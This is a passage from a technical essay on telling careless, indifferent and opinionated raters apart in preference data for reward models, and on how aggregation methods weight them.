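p_AB p_BC p_CA + (1 − p_AB)(1 − p_BC)(1 − p_CA).

The careless rater produces a cycle 22% of the time and the decided rater 0.4% of the time. Coin-flipping produces one 25% of the time, so the test is better for identifying consistent raters than for measuring how noisy the others are.

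Systematic judgments can also produce cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the order of responses is random, a rater who chooses by position produces cycles as often as one who flips a coin. A rater who judges one pair on accuracy and the next on tone may produce the same cycle every time. The absence of cycles is also weak evidence of quality. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) points out that an AI judge whose answers fit a single utility may still assign values that a person would not.

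Another test is to check where a rater disagrees with other people. Noise causes disagreements on all kinds of pairs, though fewer where the gap in shared utility is wide, while different tastes concentrate them on particular features. If the decided rater answers each pair equally often, 89% of the disagreements with the shared order are on the pair B and C, where the rater avoids the long-winded B. For the careless rater, that pair accounts for only 36%.

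With real data, one can fit the rater's weights on features such as length and tone, then check whether those weights predict disagreements on held-out pairs. If they do, the disagreements have a pattern, but it could come from taste or from a shortcut, such as treating length as a sign of quality.

### The indifferent rater

None of these tests can separate the careless rater from an indifferent rater, an attentive person who thinks the three responses are almost equally good. The careless rater's scores also fit an indifferent rater with β = 1 and utilities of 0.4, 0 and −0.4.

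Consistency, cycles and clusters depend only on the scores, so both raters give the same answer again 54% of the time and make cycles 22% of the time.

Whether a rater is careless or indifferent affects what a project should do next. More time or better pay might improve a careless rater's answers, but an indifferent rater is already doing the job properly by reporting weak preferences accurately. Telling them apart requires changing β while keeping tastes fixed, or collecting something other than choices.

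A tie option helps a little, because it lets raters say they are indifferent. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, pairs of human annotators gave the same answer in 44% of comparisons and expressed opposite preferences in 10%. In the rest, one called a tie and the other did not. Forced choices would have turned some of those ties into apparent disagreements. However, "about the same" is also the easiest answer for a rater who hasn't read the responses.

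### Questions with known answers

If we know the utility gap between two responses, we can determine a rater's β from how often they choose the better one. At a gap of two units, a rater who is right 69% of the time has a β of 0.4, and one who is right 88% of the time has a β of 1. This requires pairs of responses for which the gap is the same for every attentive rater, similar to anchor items in educational testing.

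Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give two criteria for choosing golden questions. The answer should be certain, because a thoughtful choice can't be told from a random one on a question that divides people evenly. The question should also look like the others, or raters will recognise it and pay special attention. Their algorithm selects the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of six preference datasets, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference for over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

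They tested the method on 90 workers from the recruitment site Prolific, who each chose the safer of two responses for nine prompts. Two of the nine were checks, and workers who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For half the workers, the checks were golden questions. For the others, the same two questions contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select Response 1". The table shows accuracy on the other seven questions:

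| Type of check | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated the workers better, but only by four points, with 45 workers in each condition and seven questions per worker. Accuracy here means agreement with the dataset's existing labels, on questions the researchers had chosen for their clear answers. A worker with unusual views about safety could read every word and still fail both the checks and the rest of the test.

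Very obvious questions are also poor at detecting the carelessness that a low β describes. At a gap of ten units, the careless rater is right 98% of the time and would pass two such checks 96% of the time. These questions are better at catching people who click at random. To detect a careless rater, a better question has an answer that is certain but takes some effort to find, such as a factual error in the middle of a paragraph. With a gap of two units, distinguishing a β of 0.4 from a β of 1 with 80% power would take about 70 questions per rater, which is within the range that Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend (a few tens to about a hundred).

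Golden questions distinguish an indifferent rater from a careless one only if the indifferent rater cares about those questions as much as other raters do. Someone who is indifferent between two polite answers may still care a lot about a dangerous one, and will then do well on a safety check. But if the rater's utilities are compressed by the same factor everywhere, including on the golden questions, their results will match a careless rater's.

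A check avoids this assumption if its correct answer doesn't depend on the rater's taste. For example, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses in its similarity-rating task. In a forced-choice preference task, a rater's choices between identical responses would instead measure b_k, because the responses would differ only in presentation.

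### Changing attention while keeping tastes fixed

A bonus for careful work, or a longer time limit, should raise β without altering what a rater likes. If so, every one of the rater's log-odds grows by the same factor:

(β′_k/β_k) × β_k(v_ki − v_kj) = β′_k(v_ki − v_kj).

A careless rater whose β rose from 0.4 to 1 would prefer A to B 73% of the time instead of 60%, while the indifferent rater would stay at 60%. Detecting this change with 80% power would take about 200 answers in each condition. The decided rater would still prefer C to B, perhaps more consistently. If more time reduces a rater's preference for long answers relative to their other preferences, the rater was probably using length as a shortcut.

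The bonus must not reward particular opinions. Paying raters to agree with an expert or the majority encourages them to guess what others will say, which could make a rater with firm but unusual tastes look ordinary. If the bonus has no effect, the rater may be indifferent or may lack the skill to do better, and the result would not show which.

The golden-questions experiment doesn't show whether bonuses increase attention, because every worker could earn one. Adding more checks also helps less than one might expect. If effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging a good worker would fall exponentially with the number of checks n. But workers who know the pass mark can reduce their effort until they are only just above it. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove in the same paper that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). The β measured under such a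 scheme therefore depends partly on how workers respond to the scheme.

### Response times

People tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference. Response times might therefore distinguish the two raters with identical choices, since the indifferent rater should deliberate for a long time and the careless rater should answer quickly. But reading speed, text length and interruptions also affect response times.

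To account for differences in speed between raters, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each rater's comparisons separately from fastest to slowest, then trains the reward model to give wider utility gaps to the faster ones. This requires only that a rater's faster choices indicate stronger preferences, not that a given number of seconds corresponds to a particular gap. With simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

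Kaufmann and colleagues tested response times on real human data from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses and four people judged each pair. The model that used these times performed poorly, even with the times grouped by worker and text length. The workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and explain it, which may have obscured how long they spent choosing. Using workers' own statements of whether a preference was clear or slight improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by a statistically insignificant 0.6 percentage points. Using agreement between the four workers improved it by 3.0 points.

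Even with better timing data, this method would not identify careless raters. Ranking times separately for each person removes their overall speed, which might distinguish skimming from deliberation. The method estimates the difference in utility between two responses, using one utility function for everyone. Agreement between workers doesn't identify careless raters either, since people can disagree because of noise or taste.

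### Absolute judgments as anchors

Another option is to ask raters about one response at a time, for instance whether it is acceptable and whether it is good. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* how two such questions can determine a scale that comparisons do not.

In their model, the utility that people perceive in response i follows a normal distribution with mean u_i and standard deviation s_i. The probability of preferring i to j is

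Φ((u_i − u_j)/√(s_i² + s_j²)),

where Φ plays the same role as σ but comes from the normal distribution. Their first proposition is that comparisons can't determine the level of the utilities or the common scale of u_i and s_i, much as they can't separate a rater's utilities from β.

Their second proposition is that two fixed thresholds, T₁ < T₂, remove both problems. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values for which Φ(z₁) and Φ(z₂) equal the probabilities that response i exceeds each threshold. Then

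u_i − T₁ = s_i z₁ and u_i − T₂ = s_i z₂.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

s_i = (T₂ − T₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and u_i = T₁ + s_i z₁.

Suppose "acceptable" means a utility above 0 and "good" means a utility above 1. If people call a response acceptable 84% of the time and good 50% of the time, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the response has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If they call it acceptable only 69% of the time and still call it good 50% of the time, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2.

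The spread in this model belongs to a response, not to a rater, but the same reasoning applies to one rater's repeated verdicts. Suppose rater k judges that response i exceeds a threshold T with probability σ(β_k(v_ki − T)), and the thresholds for "middling" and "good" are −1 and 1. The careless rater and the indifferent rater both give B a utility of 0, but they now answer differently:

| Verdict on B | Bad | Middling | Good |
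|---|---|---|---|
| Careless rater | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Indifferent rater | 27% | 46% | 27% |

The careless rater's verdicts are scattered, while the indifferent rater's are concentrated in the middle. This difference distinguishes them only if both mean the same thing by "good". If the indifferent rater's personal thresholds were −0.4 and 0.4, the two rows would be identical. Using thresholds therefore replaces an assumption about utilities with one about how people use words. A project can at least try to standardise that use with written definitions and examples.

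Fang and colleagues' experiments don't test this use of anchors. They trained reward models on four datasets in which several raters had judged the same pairs. These datasets have no suitable absolute judgments, so they created the anchor labels from the scores of an existing reward model or of DeepSeek judges. Anchors raised the RewardBench accuracy of a model trained on MultiPref from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. Using half of the anchor labels gave nearly the same benefit. On a second benchmark, one anchored version scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of a plain Bradley–Terry model.

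The gains may not come entirely from fixing the scale, because the anchor labels also contain a strong AI model's evaluation of each response, which the versions without anchors did not have. But the estimated means and spreads were strongly correlated without anchors and less so with them, as one would expect if the labels helped to separate the two.

### Graded answers

A graded answer, such as "A is better by 30 points", shows the size of a preference as well as its direction, so researchers can see how steeply a rater's answers rise with quality and how widely they scatter.

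Suppose rater k perceives the difference between two options as a_k(u_i − u_j) plus a random error of size s_k. If the rater only chooses between the options, the choice probabilities depend on the ratio a_k/s_k, which acts as the rationality coefficient. The careless rater has a slope a_k of 1 and an error size of 2.5, and the indifferent rater has a slope of 0.4 and an error size of 1. Both ratios are 0.4, so choices alone can't distinguish the two raters. Graded answers can, because they measure the slope and the error size separately.

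Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, fit a model of this kind to panels of AI judges. They use the probability that a judge assigns to each verdict and convert it to log-odds. In simplified notation, the log-odds from judge k on pair i are

a_k x_i + b_k + (effect of the judging conditions) + error,

where x_i is the panel's consensus preference on the pair. Each judge has its own slope a_k, offset b_k and error variance. The conditions include swapping the two responses and changing the judging instructions, and each judge can react to them differently. A judge with a pull of b toward the first position would have an offset of b in the original order and a swap effect of −2b, since the pull reverses.

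As in other models with a shared consensus, the slopes are meaningful only relative to one another, so Ba and colleagues set their geometric mean to 1. With human ratings, a careless rater who uses only the middle 40% of the scale would have a slope of 0.4 and an error of 1, the same as the indifferent rater. Graded answers can therefore distinguish the two only if people also use the scale in the same way.

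The model has no term for a rater's individual taste on particular pairs, so unusual tastes end up in the error. The decided rater's log-odds are 6, −4 and 2 on pairs where the shared gaps are 1, 1 and 2. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1 and an offset of 0, and leaves errors of 5, −5 and 0. This rater would therefore appear to have average sensitivity and a lot of noise.

Asking raters the same graded questions again separates carelessness from taste, because noise changes from one occasion to the next while taste stays the same. Half the average squared difference between two answers to the same question estimates the variance of the noise, and the remaining error variance reflects lasting departures from the consensus. Engineers check measuring instruments the same way, and Ba and colleagues cite this practice as an inspiration. Their own judges, however, answered each question once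 under each set of conditions, with settings that minimise randomness.

The paper doesn't report estimates for individual judges. It uses the model to predict which of a panel's majority decisions are wrong, and on average across five benchmarks the model did this somewhat better than the best of four simpler measures. Among the half of decisions ranked safest by the model, 14.7% were wrong, compared with 17.4% for the half ranked safest by the best simpler measure. This suggests that the model captures something real about the judges' answers, but not that it can correctly distinguish a noisy judge from one with unusual tastes.

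### Answers with no preference behind them

All these tests assume that each rater has a utility. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some answers reflect no preference, because people will answer questions they have no opinion about. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

The team examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a person rated the same exchange twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as answers without a preference and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. One participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like misreadings, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion. The team selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't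 describe answers in general, and the categories depend on the researchers' reading of the content.

Wording can have a similar effect. On PluriHarms, one annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across pairs of prompts that the team judged equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

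In Wu's study, 50 people chose between AI responses and then explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. Wu concludes that the way a question is asked partly creates the preference.

A richer model could include all this by treating an answer with no preference behind it as the limiting case of the indifferent rater, with a utility gap of zero, and an effect of wording as a presentation effect. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such extensions are possible, but argue that the cases need different treatment, because researchers should discard answers that contain no information about values, while those that depend on context may call for a better question. They also report that inconsistencies persist among people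 who pass attention checks, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence is less damaging for comparisons than it first appears, because a person may have no idea what number a greeting deserves and still reliably prefer it to an insult. Wu's participants could not see both responses when they explained their choices. They didn't remember or defend those choices, but they may still have had reasons when they made them. The experiment does weaken the case for repeating a question only once and in the same form. If the context creates the preference, the same context may create it again and make the rater look consistent. Changing the wording and the order between repeats is a stricter test.

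### Four raters and the tests

The table compares the careless, decided and indifferent raters with the position-biased rater described above, who has b_k = 2.2 and ignores content. The percentages come from the equations. The other entries are expected results, assuming the indifferent rater cares fully about the known-answer questions and all raters use words and scales the same way.

| Test | Careless | Decided | Indifferent | Position-biased |
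|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer twice, same order | 54% | 92% | 54% | 82% |
| Same response chosen twice, order swapped | 54% | 92% | 54% | 18% |
| Cycles among three responses | 22% | 0.4% | 22% | 25% if order is random |
| Disagreements with the shared order | Spread over all pairs | Mostly B against C | Spread over all pairs | Follow position |
| Known answer, gap of two units | 69% correct | 88%, if tastes agree on it | 88% correct | 50%, if order is random |
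| Bonus for careful reading | Log-odds grow in proportion | Same ranking, perhaps firmer | Little change | Weaker pull, if haste caused it |
| Response time | Short | Short when the preference is strong | Long | Short |
| Verdicts on single responses | Scattered | A and C good, B usually middling | Mostly middling | No order to follow |
| Repeated graded answers | Ordinary slope, large error | Large departures that recur | Shallow slope, small error | Shift that reverses with order |

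## What the choice of model does to the learned reward

A project that can't run tests like these must still choose a model, and that choice determines how much each rater influences the learned reward. A model with only rationality coefficients gives too little influence to a rater with strong preferences, while averaging raters' scores can give that rater too much.

### How much an answer counts

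Suppose raters differ only in β_k, and we want to estimate the utility gap d between two options of similar quality. From n answers near a tie, we can estimate a rater's log-odds with a variance of about 4/n. The log-odds equal β_k d, so we divide by β_k to get d, and the variance becomes

4/(nβ_k²).

The most precise way to combine several estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which makes the weight of an answer proportional to β_k². Maximum likelihood applies these weights automatically. An answer from the careless rater, with β = 0.4, gets 0.16 times the weight of an answer from an ordinary rater with β = 1, so about six careless answers are as informative as one ordinary answer.

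This is sensible for the careless rater, whose answers are mostly noise. But the same model fits the decided rater with a β of about 0.56, which gives this rater 0.31 of an ordinary rater's weight. The model discounts the decided rater's unusual taste as if it were error, even though this rater gives the same answer twice 92% of the time, compared with 67% for an ordinary rater.

Away from a tie, the weight of a rater's answer is β_k²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater picks the better option. At a gap of two units, the careless rater's answer carries 0.33 times the weight of an ordinary rater's, and at four units it carries 1.27 times the weight. The ordinary rater is right 98% of the time at four units, so their answers are predictable and give little information about the gap's size. The β_k² rule therefore applies to close comparisons, where the ranking is most in doubt.

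These weights can differ greatly between raters. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* reports coefficients from 0.046 to 3.51 for its panel of eight AI judges. Near a tie, one answer from the judge with the highest coefficient counts as much as about 5,800 answers from the judge with the lowest. If all eight answer equally often, the closely related Kimi and Moonshot judges supply 59% of the information, and the top three judges together supply 83%. If Kimi and Moonshot share a taste unrelated to quality, the learned reward could easily count it as quality.

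In the same work, the researchers repeatedly drew small samples of judges and comparisons from a dataset of 45 models. They measured each fit against its own full-data result, and the fit with judge coefficients came close with fewer comparisons than the unweighted fit. This shows that weighting stabilises the ranking with less data, but not that it makes the ranking more accurate.

The coefficients can also affect which raters are asked. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose both the next rater and the next question by how informative the answer is likely to be. With the coefficients above, these methods would send close comparisons to ordinary raters before the rater with the firm but unusual taste. That taste would then appear less often in the data, in addition to getting less weight in the fit.

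### Averaging the scores

Giving each rater separate scores avoids this discount, but developers who want one reward must then combine the scores. The consensus in Yu and colleagues' model is the plain average. If two ordinary raters each score A, B and C at 1, 0 and −1, and the decided rater's centered scores are 2.67, −3.33 and 0.67, the averages are 1.56, −1.11 and −0.44, so the order is A, C, B. C ranks above B even though two of the three raters prefer B, because they each prefer it by only one unit and the decided rater prefers C by four.

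If we multiply the decided rater's scores by s, B's average minus C's is

(1 + 1 − 4s)/3,

which is zero when s = ½. Halving the decided rater's scale produces a tie between B and C, and shrinking it further restores the majority's order.

Different scales can describe the same rater, because a score is the product of β_k and a utility. If the decided rater has a β of 1, this person cares four times as much as the others about the choice between B and C, and average utility favors C. If the β is 4, the rater has the same one-unit utility gap as everyone else but chooses very consistently, and average utility favors B. The choices are identical in both cases, so we cannot determine from the comparisons whether B or C has the higher average utility.

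Fitting a plain Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers gives yet another result, with B ranked above C. With equal numbers of answers from each rater on each pair, B beats C in only 49.3% of comparisons, but B beats A in 18% and C beats A in only 12%. When all pairs are equally common, the model ranks options by their total wins, and B has more wins than C.

The decided rater has less influence here because pooling averages probabilities instead of scores. Qian and colleagues point out that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to several AI judges' probabilities is equivalent to averaging the probabilities first and fitting the model to the average. A probability cannot go above 100%, so making the decided rater's preference for C over B ten times as strong would hardly change that rater's contribution.

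Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove a general version of this in *The Sign Estimator*. When the differences between responses' features follow a normal distribution, the pooled reward points in the direction of a weighted average of the raters' utilities. Each rater's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over their choices, where p is the probability that they choose one response over the other, so raters who choose decisively get little weight. In a simple example, 70% of raters prefer a response to its alternative by one unit and 30% prefer the alternative by M units. The first group chooses the response 73% of the time, so it wins at least 51% of the pooled comparisons, however large M is. Its average utility relative to the alternative, 0.7 − 0.3M, is negative once M exceeds about 2.3.

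The assumption about noise therefore also affects what the reward measures. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that different noise structures lead to different objective functions.

### Comparing strength of preference between raters

Aouad and colleagues think that pooling treats decisive raters unfairly. They interpret raters whose choices hardly vary as those who care most strongly or are best informed. Their model supports the first interpretation by assuming that all raters have the same amount of noise.

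One justification for average utility as a goal is a theorem published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955, which derives a sum of individual utilities from conditions on rational choice. However, the theorem doesn't provide a way to convert one person's units of utility into another's. Payments could provide a common unit, but a pound usually matters less to a rich rater than to a poor one.

The proposed estimator uses only the majority answer for each pair of responses. It recovers the order of average utility if raters' departures from the average are symmetric, meaning that a large departure in one direction is matched by one in the other. The three-rater example violates this condition because its one large departure has no match. In tests on simulated raters calibrated to real people, the estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

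Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a method can lose by learning from comparisons. They assume that all raters have the same β and that utilities lie between 0 and 1. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below

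(β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The worst-case value is 1.08 when β is 1, about 2.5 when β is 5 and 5.0 when β is 10. It gets worse as raters become more consistent because their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer an option. A noisy rater picks the better option more often when the gap between the options is wide, so the frequency of a choice reveals the size of the gap. A rater with no noise always picks the preferred option, however small the gap.

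For large β, the worst-case distortion of standard RLHF is at least about twice this bound. The distortion can grow exponentially with β when training must keep the language model close to its starting point. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no alternative beats on average in pairwise comparisons, achieves the bound with or without this constraint.

All these guarantees depend on all raters having the same β. If β_k varies between raters, recovering the average utility requires outside information, such as anchors or a change in incentives.

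### Giving every rater the same scale

If the data don't determine the scales, a project can set them all equal. One option is to make every rater's best and worst options differ by the same amount. Another appears in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), which found that rewards learned for different users came out on vastly different scales. It replaced each reward with the probability that the user would prefer that option to another one. That work trained a policy for individual users and did not average the results, but the same quantity can be averaged:

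| Way of combining the three raters | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.56 | −1.11 | −0.44 | A, C, B |
| Average score, decided rater's scale halved | 1.11 | −0.56 | −0.56 | A, then a tie |
| Average score, each rater's range set to 2 | 0.96 | −0.37 | −0.59 | A, B, C |
| Average probability of beating another option | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.31 | A, B, C |

Both kinds of normalisation restore the majority's order. They don't change any rater's own ranking, just as rescaling didn't change pair accuracy in Raj's experiments, but they do change the ranking that the average produces.

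Normalising prevents raters from gaining influence merely by being consistent or by using more of a rating scale. But it also removes real differences in how strongly they prefer one answer to another, so someone who finds all three answers acceptable counts as much as someone for whom one of them is dangerous.

Setting equal ranges also amplifies noise. The careless rater's scores of 0.4, 0 and −0.4 become 1, 0 and −1, which multiplies the variance of their sampling error by 6.25, exactly the reverse of the β_k² weighting. A coin-flipper's estimated scores are never quite zero in a finite sample, so the procedure would make a chance pattern look like a full-sized preference. Shrinking the scaling factor toward the group average would help, but it would leave some of the original differences in scale. Shrinking the scores before rescaling would not help, because rescaling would undo it.

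### Disagreement as error

Many methods give less weight to raters who disagree with the rest. The best argument for this comes from tasks with a right answer. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. When some raters are more accurate than others, giving them more weight can improve on a simple majority.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes such a task. Annotators vote on whether a product's category is valid, and the system adds up their votes, weighted by reliability. Annotators who voted with the result gain a fixed amount of weight, up to a maximum, and those who voted against it lose the same amount, down to zero.

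The obvious objection is that this rule measures agreement rather than reliability. If two annotators share a misunderstanding about a category, a third annotator's vote loses weight each time they classify it correctly, until the system ignores their vote. Defenders can reply that when a task has right answers, questions with known answers can set the initial weights. Chen and colleagues used this method to correct a ranking that had come out reversed. In mathematics and coding, automatic checks can often replace raters altogether.

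Neither remedy is easy to apply to preferences. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each human annotator in MultiPref while it trains a language model. Most annotators scored close to 1, but a persistent minority scored much lower, even when the method started from the assumption that nearly everyone was reliable. The paper describes this minority as noisy, but the method compares annotators with the model's own evolving preferences, so people with firm but unusual tastes would also score low.

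With Huang and colleagues' weights, the language model would learn little from a pair like B and C, on which raters firmly disagree. One can defend this as caution, because the model mostly keeps its earlier behavior where people disagree, but that behavior may already favor one side.

### Disagreement as a difference in values

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) take the opposite view in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, arguing that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), even when it doesn't improve a model's performance. A preference dataset is meant to record what people value, and people weigh accuracy, brevity and tone differently, so discarding those differences removes part of what the dataset was meant to record.

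They distinguish such differences from annotation errors, like misclicks and misread instructions, which better training and interfaces can reduce. They cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that over 30% of examples in MultiPref and another dataset, HelpSteer2, contain disagreement, and that fewer than a quarter of those cases are pure error. If that is right, treating all disagreement as error would misclassify most of it.

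In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for views that aggregation loses. Twenty Malaysian participants judged whether AI-written responses were acceptable, with three people judging the same three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses won majority approval, so choosing a single winner would drop a response that most of the judges accepted. For instance, the year of the country's independence can reasonably be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

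The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgment had been an independent random draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses. The participants' written reasons are more persuasive, since some of the dropped responses reflected coherent local or practical views. The study didn't train a reward model, and such a model could in principle give both acceptable responses high scores.

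A stronger objection is that keeping all disagreement also keeps the noise, including answers with no preference behind them. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal taste terms did not improve predictions of people's held-out choices, which is surprising if most disagreement reflects lasting values. A few fixed taste dimensions could miss values that show up differently from one question to the next, but then the differences between people would have to remain stable when the questions are repeated.

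Critics can also object that a reward model must eventually favor one response. Xu and colleagues compare this to courts, where judges who disagree issue one binding decision by majority vote but also publish dissenting opinions that later courts can use. A developer could similarly train on one reward but release each annotator's answers. HelpSteer2 initially included only averages and later added the individual answers. Releasing them preserves the minority's views for future work but doesn't change how the current model behaves.

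### Intermediate positions

Some methods try to preserve mild disagreement while discarding extreme disagreement. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for cultural minorities, but gives an answer less weight the more strongly a model of the whole population prefers the response that the minority rejected. The rationale is that large disagreements are more likely to be noise.

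Suppose 10% of answers are random and the rest come from people who share the general population's utilities. If the population prefers a response 62% of the time, an answer that contradicts this preference has an 87% chance of being genuine rather than random. If the population prefers it 98% of the time, the chance falls to 26%. But if a minority has the opposite taste and rejects that response 98% of the time, a contradicting answer from that minority has a 95% chance of being genuine. Discounting answers that contradict the majority therefore works for groups that mostly agree with everyone else, but it wrongly discounts the answers of a rater with a strong opposite preference on the pair where they disagree.

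Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting annotators by how consistent they are with themselves, over time and across changes in wording and order. A project could average these measures, or use the lowest so that one serious failure outweighs good results elsewhere. Self-consistency seems a better test of error than agreement with others, because the decided rater would pass it and the careless rater would not. But weighting by it would still penalise an indifferent rater for honestly reporting weak preferences. It could also shift the reward toward stricter views, since the more consistent annotators on PluriHarms gave higher harm ratings. Dropping questions that get inconsistent answers, instead of dropping people, would avoid penalising someone on every topic for being torn about a few.

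The treatment of disagreement can also depend on the question. In Yu and colleagues' coding example, whether answer B contains a fatal bug is a factual question, but how much explanation should accompany the code is a matter of taste. A project could test the code and keep separate utilities for style. But a single comparison mixes the two, so a rater who picks the polished answer may have missed the bug or decided that it mattered less. Asking about correctness and style separately would help, although people will still dispute which questions have a right answer. How a project treats disagreement matters less with AI judges, since it normally uses them to stand in for people and has little reason to preserve the judges' own tastes.

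When raters' values differ, a developer may not need to choose one response for everyone. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy that can answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to, including groups that overlap. They aim for a policy that no single fixed policy would beat by much in any group's comparisons. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response, and the policy can give that response, the group's distortion approaches 1, so the group loses little average utility.

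An experiment tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everyone. But the guarantee still assumes a common β within a group whose members disagree. The experiment also measured welfare by averaging the ratings, which assumes that an eight from one person is worth the same as an eight from another.
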